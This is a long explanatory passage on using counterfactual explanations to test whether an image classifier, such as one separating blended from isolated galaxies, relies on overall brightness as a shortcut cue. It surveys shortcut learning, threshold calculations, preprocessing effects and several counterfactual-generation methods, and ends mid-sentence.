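# Using counterfactual explanations to find out whether an image classifier relies on brightness

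## What a shortcut cue and a counterfactual explanation are

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited image, close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. Comparing the two images shows a change that was enough to alter the output. Researchers use such pairs to find classifiers that classify images correctly but rely on the wrong feature, such as overall brightness.

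Two galaxies at quite different distances can lie along nearly the same line of sight and overlap in a survey image. Astronomers call these galaxies blended, and call a galaxy that stands alone isolated. According to *Catalog-based detection of unrecognized blends in deep optical ground based imaging* (2025), removing unrecognised blends generally reduces the rate of gross errors in redshifts (a stand-in for distance) estimated from brightness in a few colour bands. In a hypothetical case, suppose a neural network separates the two classes with high accuracy, and someone computes the counterfactual of an isolated galaxy for the class "blended". The counterfactual shows the same galaxy, brighter, with no second galaxy, although one would expect a neighbour to appear beside it. Two galaxies usually give more light than one, so the total flux (the sum of the light in an image) may have correlated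 with the label in the training images, and the network may have learned to use it.

### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as use in the real world. A shortcut cue is the feature that such a rule relies on. It predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and it stops predicting the label when the data change.

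In a toy experiment similar to the galaxy case, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this dataset: use shape, use location, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Counting white pixels is very nearly a measurement of total flux. However, the network learned the location rule, and its performance fell to chance when the experimenters controlled for location. So a cue can be available and easy without the network using it. The architecture also affects which cue a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for image work, could not have used the location shortcut. Such a network can easily add up the light in an image,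 though.

The same failure has an older name, Clever Hans, after a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he had learned to read subtle facial expressions of his questioners and could not answer when he could not see a face. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that similarly gets its answers from a cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

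The standard documented case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both scored very well on horses, but the Fisher vector model relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. (The photographs were downloaded automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that horse pictures there very often had a copyright watermark.) Cutting the tag out of horse images markedly lowered this model's score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".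 The deep network was trained on the same data, but removing the tag hardly affected its decision on the horse images.

In one story about reliance on brightness, a military classifier learns to separate friendly from enemy tanks and does well on test photographs, but fails on the battlefield because the friendly tanks were photographed on sunny days and the enemy tanks under overcast skies. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, present this as a real event. Geirhos and colleagues list it as "the tank legend", and it is safer to treat it as a legend. The horse photographs are much better evidence because the researchers removed and added the cue and recorded the effect.

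### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Developers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set. They commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so both sets have the same statistics, including those of the shortcut cue. Suppose that 90 per cent of the blended images in a collection fall above some level of total flux and 90 per cent of the isolated ones fall below it. A rule that uses only the flux scores about 90 per cent on both sets, so developers cannot detect the shortcut from the test accuracy.

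Choosing among several trained models does not help either. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that the validation images used for that choice often contain the same correlation as the training images. Total flux is also a very simple image feature, and Delzer and Bender note that deep networks tend to settle on simple features when several cues predict the label.

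Testing a classifier on data with different statistics would expose a shortcut. In the star-and-moon example, a rule that counts white pixels would fail if the sizes of the shapes were randomised. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, which helped because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Data with different statistics are hard to get, however. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, add that many shortcuts occur naturally, as when nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water. The brightness of blended galaxies is also a natural cue, so a larger sample from the same telescope would have it too.

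### The counterfactual as an optimisation

Explanation methods are a way to look for shortcuts without new data. In ordinary usage, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) puts it, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, "all else being equal". For a classifier, researchers turn this into a search for the smallest change that alters the output. Verma and colleagues trace the formulation to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, give it in the form that suits images:

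$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a list of pixel values, and $x'$ is the edited one. The function $f$ is the classifier, and $y'$ is the target class, which is "blended" in the galaxy case. The condition $f(x') = y'$ means that the classifier puts the edited image in the target class. The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is the small region that realistic images occupy among all possible arrangements of pixel values.

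The distance $d$ measures how much an edit changes the image. Common choices are the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, and the L2 distance, which squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. In the galaxy case, the two edits are equally far from the original image under either measure, because doubling a galaxy's brightness and placing an identical copy beside it add the same light in the same shape.

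Computers handle the problem more easily when the condition on the class becomes a penalty. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, write the usual objective as

$$L(f(x'), y') + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $L$ is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily distance from the original counts. An algorithm then adjusts $x'$ in small steps that reduce the sum.

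This second formula leaves out realism, and without it the search goes wrong. Theobald and colleagues observe that the same optimisation produces adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often too small to see, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They tested the optimisation on handwritten digits, using the L1 distance and $\lambda = 0.001$, and stopped when the target class reached a probability of 0.99 or after 500 steps. When they started from a "5" and set "1" as the target, the search produced a noisy picture that didn't look like any digit. This happened even though they had trained the classifier to resist adversarial examples, which usually improves the results.

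The reason they give is that training images form islands among all possible pixel arrangements. The data barely constrain the classifier in the empty space between these islands, so the boundary between two classes can run almost anywhere there, and the shortest way across it probably passes through that space. For an image of an isolated galaxy, the unconstrained search might return a faint speckle over the sky background that flips the class, from which an astronomer would learn nothing about brightness or shape. In practice, a generator, a model that has learned what realistic images of a given kind look like, keeps the search near the manifold.

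The formula makes the realism requirement look more settled than it is. Theobald and colleagues require a realistic example *of the target class*. They propose asking an expert, and if the expert disagrees that the image belongs to that class, they call it an adversarial example. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Clarity*, repeat the requirement and make human perception the judge. By that standard, the brighter lone galaxy is not a counterfactual explanation, because any astronomer would still count one galaxy. Yet it is this disagreement between astronomer and classifier that reveals the shortcut. The condition $x' \in \mathcal{M}$ is weaker and works better for finding shortcuts. It requires a realistic image, whatever its true class, so a brighter isolated galaxy qualifies if isolated galaxies that bright exist.

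### Why a heatmap is a poor tool for a global cue

The more familiar kind of explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map. It scores each pixel's contribution to the classifier's output and displays the scores as colours over the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag with heatmaps, which work well for a tag in a corner because the colour appears on the tag and not on the horse.

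Total flux is summed over the whole image, and nearly all of it comes from the galaxy. A classifier that adds up light and one that examines shape could therefore both produce a heatmap that highlights the galaxy. Hinns and Martens criticise saliency maps in general for showing where the important pixels are but not their colour or intensity. *Explaining in Style* (2021) similarly objects that such maps can show which areas one might change to affect the classification, but not how to change them.

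That needs a qualification, because some heatmaps carry a sign. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the approximation behind gradient maps:

$$f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x) \approx \delta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for one class, and $\delta e_i$ is a tiny change $\delta$ to pixel $i$ alone. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the score, and a negative one means that dimming it does. Anyone who already suspects brightness can add up the effects of brightening every pixel by the same small fraction $\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon \sum_i x_i\, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. These estimates hold only for tiny changes, not for one as large as doubling the flux. Theobald and colleagues found with their digits that the probability of the target class stays almost flat for much of the way from one digit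 to another and then jumps. Where the probability is flat, the gradient can be close to zero even though a larger change would flip the class.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, with one of three cues added to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. When the experimenters knew which cue to look for, heatmaps picked up the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been warned about the cue failed to detect the models' reliance on it with any of the methods available. The blur is the most similar of the three cues to brightness, though it covers only the background. The study did not test counterfactual images, so it gives evidence against using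 heatmaps to find such cues but does not show that counterfactuals do better.

### Free edits and targeted edits

Researchers use counterfactual images in two ways. In a free edit, they choose the target class, and the optimisation finds any change that makes the classifier predict that class. The brighter galaxy came from a free edit. In a targeted edit, they choose the change, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the prediction changes.

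Weng, Pegios and colleagues illustrate this distinction with chest X-rays in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Patients with heart disease often have a pacemaker, so a disease classifier may learn to recognise pacemakers. A free edit from "disease" to "no disease" may alter both the pacemaker and other parts of the image, so an expert has to work out which change mattered. The targeted edit removes only the pacemaker, so a large fall in the predicted probability of disease is evidence that the classifier relies on it.

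Free edits of galaxies have the same ambiguity. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) shows galaxies of several types turned into the class "Round Smooth". The edits reduce the surrounding detail and enhance the central object. Because light and structure change together, we can't tell from the image alone which of them changed the classifier's output. But unlike targeted edits, free edits don't require someone to think of a cue beforehand.

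Targeted edits can be made without a generator, for example by cutting the tag off a horse photograph. Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of images that switch to the suspect class when the cue is added, and counted a model as relying on the cue when that share exceeded 0.85. For galaxies, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes edits that replace each galaxy with a compact point-like blob or blur it heavily, then rescale the result in every colour band to restore the original flux. These edits change the structure and keep the brightness. Testing for a brightness shortcut also requires edits that change the brightness and keep the structure, and multiplying every pixel by the same number comes close to this. Weng and colleagues' method would be awkward here because it changes only a small part of the image, on the grounds that shortcuts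 tend to be highly localised, whereas total flux is summed over the whole galaxy.

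## Checking whether brightness alone separates the classes

A network can use brightness as a shortcut only if brightness predicts the label in its training images. Anyone who has the images and labels can check this before computing any counterfactuals. In the galaxy case, whether brightness predicts the label depends partly on how galaxies overlap on the sky, but mostly on how the sample was assembled.

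### Why blended images tend to be brighter

The atmosphere makes blending more common for ground-based telescopes by smearing each galaxy over a wider patch of sky. *Simulation-Based Inference for Probabilistic Galaxy Detection and Deblending* (Mendoza, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) in which 62 per cent of galaxies overlap with a neighbour to some degree. Software can separate most blends, but 15 to 30 per cent of galaxies are likely to be unrecognised blends, which the software counts as one object.

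When two galaxies overlap, their light adds up. Astronomers express flux $F$ as a magnitude, $m = -2.5\log_{10}F + \text{constant}$, so brighter objects have smaller magnitudes. Two equally bright galaxies together have twice the flux of one, and $2.5\log_{10}2 = 0.753$, so the pair is 0.753 magnitudes brighter than either galaxy alone.

Brightness and blending are also correlated because of size. *Catalog-based detection of unrecognized blends in deep optical ground based imaging* points out that brighter sources tend to be bigger, which makes them more likely to overlap with another source. A bright image would therefore be somewhat more likely to show a blend even if the neighbour added no light.

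### Unrecognised blends in the COSMOS field

That study also measured how well simple catalogue data can identify blends in real observations. It matched a ground-based catalogue of the COSMOS field, which covers about two square degrees of sky, with much sharper images from the Hubble Space Telescope. It labelled an object as an unrecognised blend if Hubble showed a second source close by that was at most two magnitudes fainter than the whole object, and so supplied at least 16 per cent of the flux. About 17 per cent of the 138,844 objects were unrecognised blends.

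The algorithms received ten numbers per object and no images. Eight were colours, meaning differences between the magnitudes in neighbouring wavelength bands. The other two were the magnitude in one red band, the i-band, and the apparent size. The study compared several algorithms:

- a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on the label
- a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the labels of the ten most similar objects
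- a self-organising map, which sorts similar objects into cells and then flags the cells where blends are common
- four anomaly detectors, which look for objects with unusual features.

The random forest did best. When it flagged 10 per cent of all objects as blends, it caught 33 per cent of the true blends, while a random selection would catch 10 per cent. To catch 90 per cent of the blends, it had to flag about 55 per cent of all objects. The best anomaly detector was only slightly better than chance.

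The authors expected blends to be larger and brighter on average, with odd colours, but they did not expect any "simple catalog cut" (a threshold on a measured quantity such as magnitude) to separate them. The results fit that expectation. Magnitude was one of the random forest's ten inputs, so a threshold on magnitude alone could hardly have done much better than the forest.

Magnitude still carried information. Removing features one at a time and retraining the forest showed that size and i-band magnitude were the two most important features. But a forest with the colours and size, and no magnitude, performed about as well as one with all ten features. So magnitude matters mainly when the forest has few other features.

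The separation is weak partly because most of these blends have faint neighbours. Only 5,326 of the 22,233 blends were "strong", meaning that the extra source supplies at least about 40 per cent of the flux. A neighbour that supplies 40 per cent of the total makes the blend 0.55 magnitudes brighter than the main galaxy alone, while one that supplies 16 per cent makes it only 0.19 magnitudes brighter. Galaxies also differ widely in brightness without any blending. The plotted objects range from magnitude 20 to 24.5, a factor of about 63 in flux, so this variation easily masks a doubling of flux from a neighbour.

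### How well a brightness threshold can do

A short calculation shows how these two quantities, the light that the neighbour adds and the spread of the galaxies, determine the strength of the cue. It is an illustration with invented samples. Suppose that half the images are blended and half isolated, that magnitudes in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread $s$ (the standard deviation), and that blended images are brighter by $\Delta$ magnitudes on average. The best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at a distance of $\Delta/2$ from each. The share of images that it classifies correctly is then

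$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For two equal galaxies, $\Delta = 0.753$. With $s = 0.3$ this gives $\Phi(1.25)$, or about 89.5 per cent, and with $s = 1.0$ it gives $\Phi(0.38)$, or about 65 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Neighbour's share of the total flux | $\Delta$ (magnitudes) | $s = 0.3$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1.0$ |
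|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal galaxies) | 0.753 | 89.5% | 77% | 65% |
| 40% | 0.55 | 82% | 71% | 61% |
| 16% | 0.19 | 62% | 57% | 54% |

Real magnitudes are not normally distributed, because faint galaxies far outnumber bright ones up to the limit of a survey. The two classes may also have different spreads. Brightness should still be a strong cue when the galaxies are similar to each other and the neighbours are bright, and a weak one otherwise.

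A researcher who simulates blends can easily produce the case in the top left corner of the table. This can happen if they choose galaxies from a narrow range of magnitudes so that all are clearly visible, use some as isolated examples, and make the blended ones by adding a second galaxy of similar brightness. Unless they rescale the images so that both classes have the same total flux, a rule that ignores structure will classify nearly nine in ten images correctly.

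Simulations with realistic numbers of neighbours can produce an even larger gap. Mendoza and colleagues simulated pairs of images to train a network that removes the light of neighbours. One image shows a central galaxy among other sources, and the other shows the same galaxy alone, with the same noise. At their density of sources, an area the size of one image contains about five galaxies on average, including some too faint to detect. If someone reused these pairs to train a classifier for "blended" and "isolated", the blended image would be brighter in every pair, usually with more than twice the flux of its partner. The pairs suit their original purpose, because the network must learn to remove the extra light.

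A threshold learned from a narrow sample is less accurate on a wider one. In the illustration, the best threshold is the same for $s = 0.3$ and $s = 1.0$, so the accuracy of a classifier that learned it from the narrow sample would fall from 89.5 to 65 per cent on the wide one, even though the blends themselves had not changed. Statisticians call this change in the inputs covariate shift. Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration*, name robustness to it as one of the conditions for using machine learning in precision cosmology.

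### A classifier with one input

With an actual dataset, a researcher doesn't need to assume normal distributions. They can sum each image's pixel values, find the best threshold on the training images (or fit a logistic regression to the sums), and score both this rule and the network on the test images.

The comparison needs a measure that works when the classes differ in size. In the COSMOS sample, a rule that labels every object as isolated is right 83 per cent of the time but finds no blends. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes avoids this problem. So does the COSMOS study's measure, which is the share of blends caught when the classifier flags a fixed share of all objects.

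If the flux-only rule does no better than guessing, the network's accuracy can't be explained by it simply assigning bright images to one class. Brightness might still matter in combination with something else. For example, a compact bright object and an extended bright object could have different labels, and a threshold on flux alone couldn't separate them.

If the flux-only rule does nearly as well as the network, say 89.5 per cent against 91, the network may have learned little besides brightness. Or it may have learned structure but misclassify pairs that are too close together to tell apart. The overall scores can't distinguish these cases, but the images that the rule gets wrong, which are the faint blends and the bright isolated galaxies, can help. A network that relies on flux will tend to misclassify the same images, while one that relies on structure should do about as well on them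 as on the rest, although noise makes faint blends harder for any method. Images with matched flux allow a cleaner test.

If the network is much more accurate than a classifier that uses only brightness, say 95 per cent against 65, it must use some other information. It could still rely on brightness to decide the borderline cases.

### What preprocessing does to the cue

The flux-only rule should receive the same pixel values as the network, because most training code rescales images first and some kinds of rescaling remove the brightness cue.

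Rescaling the whole dataset by common numbers doesn't remove differences in brightness between objects. The COSMOS study shifted and scaled each feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over the sample. This changes the units, but a bright object stays the same number of standard deviations above the average.

Dividing each image by its own total flux makes every image sum to one, so the flux-only rule falls to chance. However, the noise can still contain information about the original brightness. Mendoza and colleagues add noise that depends on the brightness of the sky and not on the galaxies, which is realistic for faint objects. Dividing by total flux shrinks this noise more in bright images than in faint ones. A network could therefore estimate the original brightness from how grainy the background is.

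Some code divides each image by its brightest pixel instead. An image of two well-separated copies of a galaxy has about the same brightest pixel as an image of one, so it still has twice the total light after the division. The division also removes most of the differences in brightness between galaxies, which makes $s$ smaller, so the flux-only rule may score higher than it did on the raw images. But the rule's input is now the total light relative to the brightest pixel, which depends partly on structure, so a high score on these images is weaker evidence of a brightness shortcut.

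Astronomers often apply a logarithmic stretch because the centre of a galaxy is much brighter than its outskirts. The COSMOS study used a variant based on the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for bright sources and still works when noise makes a measured flux zero or negative. After a logarithmic stretch, doubling the flux adds the same amount to every bright pixel. The stretch compresses the differences between images, but the brighter image stays brighter, so the brightness cue remains.

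Brightness augmentation multiplies each image by a new random factor every time the image is used in training. In the illustration, factors with a spread of $a$ magnitudes increase the total spread from $s$ to $\sqrt{s^2 + a^2}$. For $s = 0.3$ and $a = 1.0$, the total spread is 1.04, and the accuracy of the best threshold for equal pairs drops from 89.5 to about 64 per cent. Augmentation therefore weakens the cue a lot but does not remove it. The factor also multiplies the noise, so the ratio of galaxy to noise still depends on the original brightness.

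### Why a network might use the easier cue

Even if the check shows that brightness is a strong cue, it is not obvious why a network would use it instead of structure. The galaxies also differ in structure, which should predict the label at least as well as brightness does.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data from two hidden features, a "core" feature that gave the right label 90 per cent of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was no more predictive. They made the shortcut feature more available by multiplying its contribution to the input.

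When both features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough multiplier, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. The effect grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In a simplified two-layer case, the bias is provably absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear unit.

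To measure reliance, they tested each network on a grid of artificial cases, in many of which the two features indicated different classes, and compared its decisions with those of the statistically best classifier for the same data. When two features are correlated, the best classifier may use both, so some reliance on the shortcut feature is not a fault. They therefore counted as bias only the reliance beyond that of the best classifier.

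In a further experiment, Hermann and colleagues used images that each contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and varied the size of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive.

By these standards, total flux should be highly available because it is a plain sum over pixels, whereas detecting a second galaxy takes a nonlinear comparison between parts of the image. Hermann and colleagues also cite earlier findings that networks favour features with a linear relation to the label. But they did not test overall brightness, so its availability is an inference. The star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues is a reason for caution, since it learned to classify by location even though counting white pixels would have worked.

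Other research has examined how well networks use shape. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported in September on a study in the journal *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 deep networks of many designs. According to a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small objects, which preserved the details but destroyed the outline.

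No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and all of them did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail" for a cat or a butterfly. Networks trained on both images and text were more similar to people overall, but lost that advantage when the object's global shape was disturbed or was the only cue left.

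*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found a gap in the same direction. When images contained only an object's outer contour, filled with a conflicting texture, five leading networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of trials, compared with 87 per cent for people. The two tests differed somewhat, because people were told to judge by shape and the networks were not.

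These experiments give a reason not to assume that a network has learned structure, but they don't show that a network which is poor at shape will fall back on brightness. The networks tested fell back on texture and fine detail. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise describes the shortcuts of current vision networks as local and high-frequency, meaning that they depend on small, rapidly varying details. Total flux, by contrast, has no detail. A second galaxy also often shows up as a second bright peak, which is a fairly local pattern and easier to detect than the outline of a cat. The work of Hermann and colleagues better supports the idea that a network has learned brightness instead.

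### Edits built from class averages

The flux-only rule requires someone to suspect brightness. There is also a way to look for differences between two classes of images without naming a suspect, and it produces edited images that closely resemble counterfactual explanations. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, start with CLIP, a network that converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. They average the embeddings of each class and subtract one average from the other. To edit an image with the embedding $c$, they compute

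$$\hat{c} = c + \omega\,\big(\bar{c}_{\text{target}} - \bar{c}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of a class and $\omega$ sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then produces a picture from $\hat{c}$. It starts from noise that would have reproduced the original image, so most of the picture stays the same.

The method works with few images. On most datasets, the quality of the edits stopped improving at around 50 images per class. The method can also show people differences they would otherwise miss. In a test with two kinds of simulated black hole, ten people who studied the edits for three minutes averaged 90.8 per cent accuracy on new images, against 78.6 per cent for ten people who studied ordinary examples.

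The edits come from class averages, so they include whatever else differs between the classes. Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, to show Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. The edits changed the background more than the plant. For galaxies, an edit from "isolated" to "blended" might brighten the image if the blended examples are brighter and CLIP encodes the difference.

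However, such an edit wouldn't show what a particular classifier relies on. Chiquier and colleagues use a classifier only to choose the weakest edit that changes its prediction, so the direction of the edit doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose two networks learned from the same galaxy images, but one relies on total flux and the other on the number of peaks. The method would edit an image of an isolated galaxy in the same direction for both, and if that direction included extra light, the image would get brighter even for the network that ignores brightness.

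Edits that leave brightness unchanged don't show that the classes are equally bright, either. When Chiquier and colleagues turned dachshunds into corgis, the edits mostly changed the dogs, even though the dataset showed one breed in the jungle and the other in the desert. Total flux is easy to measure, so plotting it for each class is a more reliable check. The edits are more useful for finding cues that nobody has thought to measure.

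## Choosing a counterfactual method that can show a brightness change

Most counterfactual methods use the classifier to guide the edit, unlike edits built from class averages, but they differ in the changes they can make. A method that can only alter small patches will return a small patch even if the classifier uses nothing but the image's total brightness. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a method can change the whole image.

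An edit could add the same amount of light to an image of an isolated galaxy by brightening the galaxy by a constant factor, covering the frame with a faint, even glow, or adding a second galaxy. To distinguish a brightness shortcut from reliance on structure, a counterfactual method must be able to produce both the brighter galaxy and the second galaxy, and it shouldn't favour either for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

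### Swapping regions between images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method that copies parts of one image into another. The method starts with the image to be explained and a "distractor", a second image that the classifier already puts in the target class. The classifier's convolutional layers turn each image into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers representing its content. The algorithm tries to change the predicted class by replacing as few cells of the first image as possible with cells of the distractor.

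Checking every combination of swaps would take too long, so the algorithm makes one swap at a time. It tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats until the class changes. On a 16 by 16 grid, the first round takes 65,536 trials. A faster, gradient-based version found the same swaps in about 80 per cent of cases on bird photographs.

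Swapping cells works well for birds that differ in the beak, but poorly for brightness. To make a whole galaxy brighter, the algorithm would have to swap every cell that the galaxy covers, and it penalises each swap. If a network only adds up light, the most effective swap would probably replace a cell of empty sky with the brightest cell of a blended image, so the explanation would point to a second source beside the galaxy. An astronomer could mistake this for evidence that the network recognises structure.

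*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) added a rule that a region can be replaced only by one showing the same kind of part, such as a head by another head. An equivalent rule for galaxies would have the opposite bias, because it would let a brighter core replace a dimmer one but would not let a neighbour replace empty sky.

### Edits from the classifier's own evidence

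Most later methods use a generator to keep edits realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that this explains one black box with another, because an edit may reflect the generator or the optimisation instead of the classifier. The method it proposes has no generator. A tool called ReX first examines training images that the classifier labels positive. For each one, it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the positive label when the rest of the image is masked out. To edit an image that the classifier labels negative, the algorithm then does the following:

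1. It finds the most similar positive image and collects the pixel values in that image's minimal set.
2. It places a small rectangular mask on the negative image.
3. It moves each pixel under the mask towards the nearest of the collected values, in growing steps, until the class changes.
4. If the class doesn't change within a set distance from the original, it starts again with a larger mask.

The paper tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. It measured how much each image changed with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a trained network. The method changed the class of 85 per cent of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and of 67 per cent of the skin images within 0.48. At small distances it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. With looser limits, the GAN and the diffusion model changed the class of more skin images, but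 altered the images heavily to do so.

The mask could in principle grow to cover a whole galaxy, but the algorithm stops at the first mask that works. For a network that adds up light, a small bright patch may be enough. The edit would then seem to show a brighter core if the patch is on the galaxy, or a neighbour if it is on empty sky.

The user can choose where to place the mask, which makes the method more useful for this problem. They could place it on the galaxy in one run and on the sky beside it in another, then compare how much extra light each run needed. Similar amounts would suggest that the network responds to the light and not to where it appears. The method is also deterministic, so repeated runs give the same edit.

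### Searching the latent space of an autoencoder or flow

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image. A search over latent vectors usually stays close to realistic images because the decoder has learned to produce images like its training data. Changing one latent number can affect every pixel, so the search can brighten a whole galaxy if the decoder has learned to produce galaxies of different brightness.

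Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, search for a new latent vector $z'$ that minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{dec}}\max\big(0.5+\epsilon-p(y'\mid x'),\,0\big)+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\lVert z-z'\rVert_2-\lambda_{\text{plaus}}\log p_F(z'\mid y')+\lambda_{\text{perc}}\,\text{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

where $z$ is the original's latent vector and $x'$ is the image that the decoder draws from $z'$. The first term falls to zero once the target class has a probability slightly above one half ($\epsilon$ is 0.05 in their experiment on faces). The second and fourth terms keep the edit close to the original, in the latent space and in LPIPS. The third term rewards latent vectors that are typical of the target class. Its density $p_F$ comes from a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can calculate how probable a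 given vector is.

On handwritten digits, the edits were more typical of the target class than those of two older methods, with a log density of −120.7 against about −134 for *Clarity*. They were also farther from the originals, with an L2 distance of 16.0 against 13.9.

For a brightness shortcut, the third term has the same drawback as requiring a realistic example of the target class. It rewards adding a neighbour even if the classifier responds only to brightness. A density learned from the training images of all classes would avoid this.

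#### The galaxy morphology study

*Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* uses an invertible flow as part of the classifier itself. The data are 17,736 survey images in three colour bands, which volunteers sorted into ten shape classes. An encoder compresses each image into a latent vector with two parts, one for class information and one for everything else. The flow maps the class part into a space where each class forms a cluster, and the model assigns an image to the class with the nearest cluster centre.

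Counterfactuals are easy to compute because the boundary between two classes is flat. The algorithm moves the image's point straight across the boundary, runs the flow backwards to get a latent vector, and decodes that vector. The part of the vector that holds everything else stays the same.

The model classified about 80 per cent of images correctly, but only 41 per cent of disturbed galaxies. The edited images had a structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Edits between round and cigar-shaped galaxies changed the elongation as expected. The edits also clearly showed central bulges and the bars of barred spirals.

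Edits between spiral types were poor, and the images for different types looked nearly the same. According to the paper, compression removes fine structure before classification, so neither the flow nor the decoder has that information. A faint neighbour close to a galaxy is also fine structure, so a similar model for blending might lose it. Its edits would then show brightness changes more easily than structural ones.

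The training compares original and decoded images by the features of a pretrained network rather than by pixel values, so it doesn't directly require the decoder to reproduce total flux. To reduce the effect of decoding errors, the study adds the difference between the edited and unedited decoder outputs to the original image. This cancels errors that both outputs share, but not errors in the size of a change, such as a change in brightness.

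The study's model also explains its own classifier, so someone who already has a blending network can't use the model to explain that network's decisions. They would need a separate generator and a search that uses their network's output.

### Guiding a diffusion or rectified-flow model

A rectified-flow model removes noise step by step, as a diffusion model does, but along straighter paths. During training, it receives mixtures of a clean latent vector $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

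$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon$$

and learns to predict the direction from the clean vector to the noise. Subtracting $t$ times this direction from $z_t$ gives an estimate of the clean vector, written $\hat z_t$. To make a counterfactual, an algorithm adds noise to the original image and then removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target class.

Zeid and Bender use this approach in SCE-LITE-HQ. At each step, they change $z_t$ to reduce

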